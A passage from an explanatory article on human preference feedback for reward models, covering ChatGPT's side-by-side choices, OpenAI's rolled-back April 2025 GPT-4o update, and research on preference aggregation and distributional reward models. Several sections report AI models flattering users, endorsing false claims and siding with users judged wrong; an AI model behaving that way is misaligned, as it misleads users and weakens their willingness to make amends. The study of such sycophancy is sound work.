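Developers can also use the votes to train reward models, as Nvidia did. Arena has published samples of its data, including 140,000 conversations from text battles. It also gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. According to Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, Arena has also used more than 5 million votes to train its own router, Max.

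Style control changes the ratings but not the votes. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model on those votes therefore also trains it on visitors' preference for longer responses and on any factual errors the visitors failed to notice.

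## ChatGPT's users as judges, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike visitors to Arena, who come to compare chatbots, ChatGPT's users are usually in the middle of something else when OpenAI shows them two responses side by side and asks them to choose. They have a real use for the answer, which paid raters don't. But they are untrained, may not read both responses, and can ignore the question.

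### What ChatGPT asks, and where the answers go

In May 2023, ChatGPT's users could press thumbs up or thumbs down, write a comment, or ask for a new response and mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes also showed two responses and asked the user to choose one, as Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation*. A thumbs-down can show that a response is bad, which a choice between two responses can't, but like any rating it depends on how strict the user is.

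Users on OpenAI's forum have quoted two versions of the side-by-side question. One reads "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The other begins "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." The first wording suggests that OpenAI uses the choices for training, and the second suggests that it is testing a new model. Lambert notes that choices collected inside an application may be used to train future models or only to compare models.

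OpenAI doesn't say in its help pages from mid-2026 whether a user's choice between two responses trains a reward model. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on a whole conversation if the user gives feedback on it, even if that user has opted out of training. The only example it gives is the thumbs buttons. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users among the sources for OpenAI's models, but it doesn't mention side-by-side choices either. Google is no more specific about the votes it collects in AI Studio, its site for developers. It says the votes help it understand which responses users find most helpful.

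OpenAI has used user feedback to train reward models before. Cooper and Zafiroglu write that the company trained them on ChatGPT users' reports of false responses, combined with additional labelled comparisons, and that these models made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts.

### Forced choices and missing answers

Complaints on OpenAI's forum show how asking users to choose between responses can go wrong, though not how often it does. In *Stupid Feature*, a user describes two responses that differed only in whether the first word was capitalized. Asking users to choose between nearly identical responses wastes a click but does little harm.

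The same user often got two wrong answers and had to pick one, with no way to mark both as wrong. The user would have preferred separate buttons for good and bad responses.

Another user wrote in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* that they had to scroll sideways through both responses on an iPad, and often skipped the question or picked at random when short of time. If 40% of clicks are random, the flip rate is 20%. By the earlier rule for random flips, 2.8 times as many comparisons would make up for this, and a service as large as ChatGPT can easily collect that many.

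Missing answers are harder to deal with. The user who wrote *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* deletes the chat whenever the question appears. Suppose 70% of users are in a hurry and prefer the shorter of two responses, while the other 30% have time and prefer the longer one. If 10% of the hurried users answer and 60% of the others do, the longer response wins 72% of the recorded choices, however much data is collected, even though most users prefer the shorter one.

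Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed a thumbs button, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly on AI forums and partly by asking people beforehand whether they had given feedback, so the survey can't show how people who give feedback differ from ChatGPT's users in general.

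The question can also come at a bad time. The iPad user was discussing a father's Alzheimer's disease in Temporary Chat when a comparison appeared. OpenAI says it doesn't train on temporary chats but may train on any conversation a user gives feedback on. It doesn't explain on its help page which rule applies when a user gives feedback in a temporary chat.

### The update and the rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

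By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. In it, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

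According to the later explanation, OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether a response is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec (the company's written principles for how its models should behave) and is liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and brought in fresher data.

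Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes that each pass when tested alone can fail when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while newer signals score the honest response 0 and the flattering one 1. If the newer signals make up 20% of the total reward, the honest response gets 0.80 and the flattering one 0.52. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the totals become 0.60 and 0.64, so training favours the flattering response.

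OpenAI used side-by-side comparisons to test the update before launch, but did not list them among the new rewards. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which responses they preferred in the comparisons, and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

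A test of this kind could hardly have caught the problem. Training had rewarded thumbs-up, and the test also counted thumbs-up as a sign of success. The side-by-side choices were a more independent measure, but they also record what a user likes on first reading. OpenAI's account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or which measures showed that preference.

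OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some versions early.

### How strongly choices favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used a language model to label each response's features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices when the other features were equal. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. The reward model they examined also favoured truthful responses, and this conflicts with favouring agreement only when the user is wrong.

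*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites the same research's finding that raters prefer sycophantic responses to correct ones at significant rates. It argues that more preference data can never solve this, because a rater has to reduce many reasons to one choice, and agreement with the user is a visible feature that is still reflected in that choice.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that the strength of the preference varies widely across settings where people choose between responses. This suggests that the form of the question isn't the whole explanation. They took nearly 42,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four responses. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step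 scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
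| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, where agreeing is the right response. But Arena's visitors favoured agreement even more when a claim about morals or relationships was invalid, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors pick whatever they personally like, whereas Community Alignment raters may think more about values. The prompts and responses also differed, so we can't tell what caused the difference. The language model judge seems reasonably reliable, since its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

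### How training amplifies a weak preference

A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the policy. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won in 35.5% of pairs and lost in 24.9%, and the two responses were equally agreeable in the rest. So when the responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.35 to the score of every agreeable response, and the responses are otherwise equally good. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will then agree 67% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Even the tiny preference in Community Alignment, a score gap of 0.10, raises agreement to 73% at β = 0.1. In practice, the scores also depend on accuracy and much else, which can work against agreement.

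Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false claim. Let p be the starting model's chance of endorsing it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over its endorsing responses, and M₀ the same average over all its other responses. Then

change in the chance of endorsing = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

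where Z is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the starting model never endorses the claim, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

The exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose a model endorses a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and corrections all score 0. Nine in ten endorsements score −0.5, but one in ten is unusually charming and scores 2. Endorsements average −0.25, which is worse than corrections, and weaker training with β = 5 reduces them from 20% to 19% of responses. Stronger training with β = 0.5 raises them to 59%. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

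Under gentle training, the average scores do decide the direction, and they depend on comparisons between an endorsement and a correction. The endorsement can win most of these comparisons and still have the lower average score. If raters prefer the endorsement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the correction's average score is slightly higher.

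Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made endorsement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, so optimising a learned score can also make a model more truthful.

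They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because a user with a false belief is likely to favour a response that agrees with it. ChatGPT's users judge responses to their own prompts. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures give it mixed support. Arena's visitors, who judge responses to their own prompts, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, but Anthropic's workers, who also wrote their own messages, hardly favoured it.

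Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a response endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops endorsement from rising is β × log(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with β = 0.5, this penalty is 0.88 and keeps endorsements at 20%. The researchers derived the penalty but did not test it in training. They do cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects endorsement, and the policy may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

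### Advice that people like and what it does to them

A developer can more easily check whether a model corrects a false fact than decide how it should respond to a user who describes a quarrel with a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

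On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful acts, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The paper's main finding is that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, in which case it means 49 percentage points, not a relative increase of 49%.

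One Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The models didn't always side with the user. KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a radio report on the study, describes someone who, for fun, had kept another person waiting on a video call for 30 minutes. Some models' replies called this hurtful, while others suggested that the user was just setting a boundary.

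Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people had judged them wrong, and read a response that either sided with them or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to affirm what the participant had done or to disapprove of it.

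| Effect of the affirming responses | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a critical response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. Yet participants rated the affirming responses about 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for similar advice. Neither giving the response a warmer tone nor telling participants that a person had written it made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

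If a developer had used the participants' ratings as a reward, training would have favoured the responses that made them less willing to apologise. But each participant saw only one kind of response, so nobody chose between the two. A side-by-side comparison might give a different result if the critical response made the affirming one look like flattery.

The experiments had no neutral condition either, because participants often read attempts at neutral responses as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody could check who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Fault was clearer in the imagined disputes, but they were less realistic.

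### Asking later

In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure it. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's users couldn't change their feedback once they had sent it. A delayed rating would let someone who acted on bad advice report the result. But a rating given a month later covers many responses, and the developer has to work out which of them influenced it.

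Waiting also helps only if the user's opinion changes. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more convinced that they were right. Someone who never apologised to a friend might still blame the friend a month later, and still think the chatbot gave good advice. Cheng and colleagues want developers to optimise for long-term social outcomes as well as satisfaction, but their experiments didn't test this. Optimising for those outcomes would require evidence beyond the user's own ratings.

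### Written principles and personal settings

Written principles don't depend on what users like in the moment. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the April update, and the company had no launch test to check whether the model followed it.

Written criteria can even encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with another language model as the judge, using criteria based on values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, criteria that emphasised a value led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. The team had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

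OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. This may reduce complaints without reducing sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, the largest effect of any change they made when the models were in use. Their experiment didn't test personalities chosen by the user, which are different from profiles of the user.

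### Inferring preferences from what users say next

Another approach is to infer users' preferences from their next message instead of asking them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, started with about 149,000 multi-turn conversations between ChatGPT and its users. They used GPT-4 to detect signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about an error. It found such signs in about 13% of the conversations, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction.

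In the main version of the method, a response that drew a complaint becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to want and writes a new response to match, which becomes the preferred one. Users don't compare the two. The team used the resulting dataset of 20,281 examples to train three small language models, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation.

Training on these pairs raised one model's win rate on ArenaHard from 15.4% to 32.4%. Training on pairs that GPT-4 had both written and judged raised it to 30.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on real users' feedback. On held-out conversations, another model trained on the users' feedback won 45.5% of comparisons with its counterpart trained on GPT-4's own preferences and lost 38.8%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and when it also received a summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to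 50.8%.

The method doesn't interrupt users, and it collects complaints that arise only after they have tried to use the response. But it has its own selection problem, since satisfied users often say nothing. Shi and colleagues also warn that some users want harmful things, so they told the models to keep the preferred responses safe.

Their tests measured how well responses matched users' wishes, not whether the models became less sycophantic. Flattery would also produce many of the signs of satisfaction. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, the method can record dissatisfaction, mark the correct answer as rejected and use GPT-4 to write one that suits the user better.

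## When the people choosing disagree

When two raters choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Anthropic's published comparisons can't show which because, unlike three later datasets, they don't record who made each choice.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people to rate chatbots' responses and linked the ratings to each person's survey answers about their background and values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which people chose among four responses. For CoVal, OpenAI asked participants to rank answers to questions on which values differ. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited the participants, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, analyse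 what they said.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | Born in 75 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Living in 19 |
| Responses shown | Up to four, then two | Four | Four |
| Answer | A slider position for each | A pick of the best | A ranking |
| Also recorded | Survey profile and written feedback | Reasons for 44% of the choices | Reasons, and ratings of written criteria |

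### What the three datasets found

PRISM's participants spoke English and came from Prolific, a platform for paid research. They talked to 21 language models about anything they liked, about their values, and about subjects that divide their community. Several models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less.

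The models' ranking depended on who was choosing and what they were discussing. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and a small model from Mistral rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. A firmer result is that no model pleased most people. In a sample that roughly matched the US census, the most popular model ranked first in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

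Community Alignment is much larger, with 233,319 choices, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same four responses, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. The typical participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a person's consistent preferences from mistakes. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people's values differed widely within every country.

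CoVal's participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could add their own. These criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. People also disagreed about milder questions, such as whether the world should stop eating beef. Of the 14 who ranked four answers to that question, seven put a list of considerations first, five an answer about personal freedom, and one an answer about culinary heritage. The other tied the list with the answer about personal freedom.

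OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by the company's written principles, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The model had already been trained partly on human preference data, so its rankings weren't an independent reading of the principles.

### Responses too alike to reveal a difference

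People can only express a preference between responses that differ. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, people's choices among them can't show this disagreement.

Developers usually sample each response independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 60 everyday prompts, using two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. On average, a set of four responses from the same model included a traditional response only 15% of the time, and one that favoured security 30% of the time.

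If responses are independent and equally likely to be traditional, that 15% means each has about a 4% chance of being so. Making the wording more random did not reliably make the values more varied. Using 21 models instead of one didn't solve the problem either, because in English they all leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

The remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes a kind of response less likely once the set already contains one. One model writes all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that favoured security rose from 30% to 53%. If responses were sampled independently, each with a 4% chance of being traditional, a set would need about 22 responses to reach 60%.

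To see whether this helps training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the responses to PRISM's prompts that were closest to a given value. GPT-4o then judged whether the fine-tuned models or the original model came closer to that value. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses won only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the more varied sets won about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows that models can learn a consistent preference from varied responses, but not that real people's preferences are so consistent. The instruction may also produce exaggerated positions that few people would choose, so Community Alignment includes an ordinary Llama response alongside three varied ones in the first turn.

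Zhang and colleagues also report that the models' English responses match only 41% of people's value scores. That figure is less secure, because each person answered 20 prompts and perhaps seven of them concerned each scale. Someone choosing at random on seven prompts would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the variation between people is due to chance. But chance can't explain why people's scores centred on the balanced position while the models' scores lay to one side of it.

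### Two questions, two winners

Varied responses reveal disagreement between people, which an ordinary reward model has to fit with one score per response. The message about loss could get a secular reply (A), one that mentions both friends and faith (B), or a religious one (C). Suppose 55% of people rank these A, B, C from best to worst, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

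If raters see every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with scores of 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The table compares its predictions with what people choose.

| Pair | Prefer the first response | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A beats each of the others with 55% of the choices, so its average win rate is 0.55. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 0.725. C's average is 0.225. B has the highest average even though most people prefer A to B.

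If the same people see all three replies and pick the best, A gets 55% of the picks, B gets 45% and C gets none. Under Luce's formula, A's score is 0.20 higher than B's, while C's score keeps falling for as long as training continues.

The difference carries over to the policy. If the original model writes the three replies equally often and β is 0.5, the scores from pairs lead to a policy that writes B 72% of the time, while the scores from three-way picks by the same people among the same replies lead to one that writes A 60% of the time.

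The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. A ranks above B if more than about 69% of the comparisons are between A and B. A policy that rarely writes religious replies would produce such a mix without anyone intending it.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the result for pairs holds in general. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, religion or instructions. When hidden context varies, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average wins against the others.

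The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and scores that can be adjusted independently. Under these conditions, training stops changing the scores when each option's predicted average win rate equals the observed one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the final scores rank the options by their observed average win rates. A real reward model uses one network to score all responses, so it may only approximate this ranking.

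Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, have several objections to the Borda count. The example shows that it can reject an option that would win a majority vote against each of the others.

It also makes the winner depend on an option that can't win. Nobody ranks C first, but A would win if C were removed. Adding a near-copy of C would raise B's average to about 0.82 and leave A's at 0.55. As the first section explained, pairwise comparisons keep a response from losing votes to its own near-copies, but near-copies of a weak response can still change which response wins.

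Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls. B loses its lead over A once nearly two-thirds of A's supporters, or 35% of all raters, do this. A paid worker has little reason to try this, but an organised group that wants a chatbot to favour its politics might.

The count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from richer families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% each gain 10. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons. Numerical ratings such as PRISM's could show the larger benefit, but only if people used the scale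 in similar ways.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking violates at least one of three modest requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should place it higher. The group's order of two options should not depend on how people rank a third. No single person's preferences should always determine the group ranking.

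The Borda count's choice can also be reasonably defended. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. If a product must give all its users the same response to a message about grief, a reply that nobody ranks last may be a better default than one that a small majority loves and everyone else dislikes. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone, but argues that defaults are powerful enough to justify asking the public about them.

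This defence depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which a ranking doesn't show. If B is a vague reply that A's supporters find nearly useless, while B's supporters would hardly mind A, the compromise is a poor one. A developer who uses the usual loss also gets this compromise without deciding on it. Hitzig and colleagues make the same general point about scores built from CoVal's criteria, writing that when people are split, any single score encodes "a particular compromise".

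### A distribution instead of one number

A reward model could instead predict how much opinions of a response vary, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. The model estimates a range of possible scores for each response, so it can distinguish a response that half the raters love and half hate from one that everyone finds mediocre.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The comparisons had no task labels, but the model still detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They then lowered the scores of responses that had a wide range of possible scores. Many jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a system's safety training, set helpfulness against harmlessness, so the reward model became much less likely to prefer responses that complied with them.

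A simple version gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, as in Thurstone's model but with a different spread for every response. With Φ for the share of a bell curve below a given value, the prediction is

P(A over B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(spread A² + spread B²))

In the grief example, suppose A has a mean of 1.8 and a spread of 10, B a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2, and C a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.2. The formula predicts 53% for A over B, 57% for A over C and nearly 100% for B over C, all within about two points of the real shares. A's wide spread represents the disagreement about it, which a single score left out. The developer still has to choose a winner, because A has the highest mean but B has the highest 10th percentile, which measures how a response does with the people who like it least.

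Choices alone can't determine the means and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) solves this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether its quality passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold.

A response's pass rates at two thresholds determine both its mean and its standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and a response passes them 84% and 50% of the time, its mean must be 1. Its standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. A response that passes them 69% and 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2.

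The researchers trained Llama models on four datasets in which several people or language models had judged each pair. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter versions on RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread | With threshold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

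Predicting a spread made little difference until the team added the threshold labels. Those labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, not from people, and the ordinary reward models didn't receive them. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger judge's opinion rather than from accounting for disagreement. A fairer test would give an ordinary reward model the same extra information. The results also varied by benchmark. After training on MultiPref, the ordinary model scored 59.3% on a second benchmark, while one version with threshold labels scored 58.2%.

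In reinforcement learning, the new reward models kept improving the policy's responses, as scored by a separate reward model. The mean-and-spread model without threshold labels soon led to over-optimisation. Selecting responses by a low percentile also worked better than by a high one.

This approach needs several judgments per pair to measure disagreement well. It also needs the threshold labels, although Fang and colleagues lost little accuracy when they used only half of them. It doesn't need a profile of the user, so it adds little privacy risk, and it can't flatter individuals because everyone gets responses from the same scores. But a policy that avoids disagreement may become bland and withhold information that a minority needs. In the Pell Grant example, a penalty for disagreement would count against the answer that helps poorer students most.

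### A score for each group or person

If the developer knows who is asking, it can train a separate reward model for each group. In the grief example, the 55% would get A and the 45% would get B, so everyone would get their first choice rather than a compromise. Methods of this kind use demographic data, group membership or a person's own past choices.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a separate policy for each set of values is feasible once the training responses differ enough. But their survey shows that country is a poor way to group people by values, because values varied so much within each of the five countries that a national reward model would still pool many of the same disagreements.

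To see what can happen when one group chooses for everyone, Kirk and colleagues drew samples of PRISM participants, found the model each sample rated highest, and calculated how well that model would suit other people. Samples of men generally made worse choices for the US population than representative samples of the same size. Samples of white participants made slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white.

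With personal scores, nobody has to choose the groups in advance, but there is very little data for each person. The typical PRISM participant rated 19 sets of responses, and the typical Community Alignment participant judged 67. Even if all of a person's answers concerned the same question, an estimate of how often they choose one side would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points with 19 answers and 12 with 67. The answers actually cover many subjects, so a practical model would have to learn most of its score from everyone's answers and only a small adjustment from each person's.

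The data are also sensitive. PRISM contains conversations about abortion, religion and family, along with the participants' age, ethnicity and beliefs. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for identifying details and prohibited attempts to identify anyone, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. A company that personalises its chatbot has to keep similar information about its customers, or infer it from what they write.

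Personal scores also carry the greatest risk of sycophancy, because the reward model learns what each user likes to hear. Giving users different replies makes sense when they disagree about how to comfort someone, but not when they disagree about whether a vaccine works, and their choices alone don't show which kind of disagreement it is. Kirk and colleagues warn that preferences can conflict with a person's own interests, for example when users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence of harm. A developer could let tone and emphasis vary between users while holding every reply to the same standard of accuracy, but someone would have to decide which differences to allow. OpenAI wants public input on the limits of personalisation as well as on the defaults.

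### Choosing the rule openly

A developer that needs one answer for everyone could choose a voting rule deliberately and explain why. The rules disagree about the grief example.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A | 55% rank it first |
| Majority against each rival | A | 55% prefer it to B, and 55% to C |
| Borda count | B | Highest average win rate |
| Fewest last places | B | Nobody ranks it last |
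| Pairwise Rank Centrality | B | Highest long-run share, 51% |

Kirk and colleagues used Pairwise Rank Centrality to rank the 21 models in PRISM. The method models a person who starts with one option, repeatedly draws a rival at random, and switches to it with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it to the current option. An option's score is the long-run share of time the person spends on it. In the grief example, the scores are 51% for B, 38% for A and 11% for C. Wins against strong options count for more than they do in a Borda count, but B wins under both methods here.

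Hitzig and colleagues also needed a single ranking for a whole group when they tested scores built from CoVal's criteria. They averaged each answer's position across the participants' rankings, which gives the same order as a Borda count when everyone ranks every answer. The scores matched this group order on about 75% of pairs, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Averaging removes both mistakes and differences of taste, so a score can match the group's order quite well and still often mispredict individual choices.

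Applying a voting rule to a single prompt requires many people to judge the same responses. Even ten may not be enough when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of a population prefers A to B, a majority of ten people drawn at random will favour B 26% of the time, and the ten will split evenly 23% of the time. Extra raters also leave less money for new prompts, so the reward model has to predict the group's preference on more prompts that nobody voted on.

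Developers can hold a vote on one prompt without keeping a lasting profile of anyone, but to check how minorities fare, they must still record who belongs to them. A shared rule also does not adapt its answers to each user's beliefs, although it can still reward what most people like to hear.

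## Inspecting what a trained reward model rewards

A reward model scores responses without explaining the scores. Raters may have favored something nobody meant to reward, as they did with copied summaries, and the model may add preferences that no rater expressed. Researchers have looked for both problems by examining the raters' choices, by scoring every possible one-word answer, and by editing one feature of a response to see whether its score changes.

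### Readable features in the choices

Most studies of preference data test for features that someone already suspects, such as length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find features without guessing them first.

The method starts with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a list of numbers that represents how the two differ, but people can't interpret it directly. The method therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each list from 32 features, of which only about four may be active for any pair. With so few available, the network can rebuild the lists most accurately if each feature stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs. In the egg example, B's bullets and its mention of large eggs might activate two features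 and leave the rest at zero.

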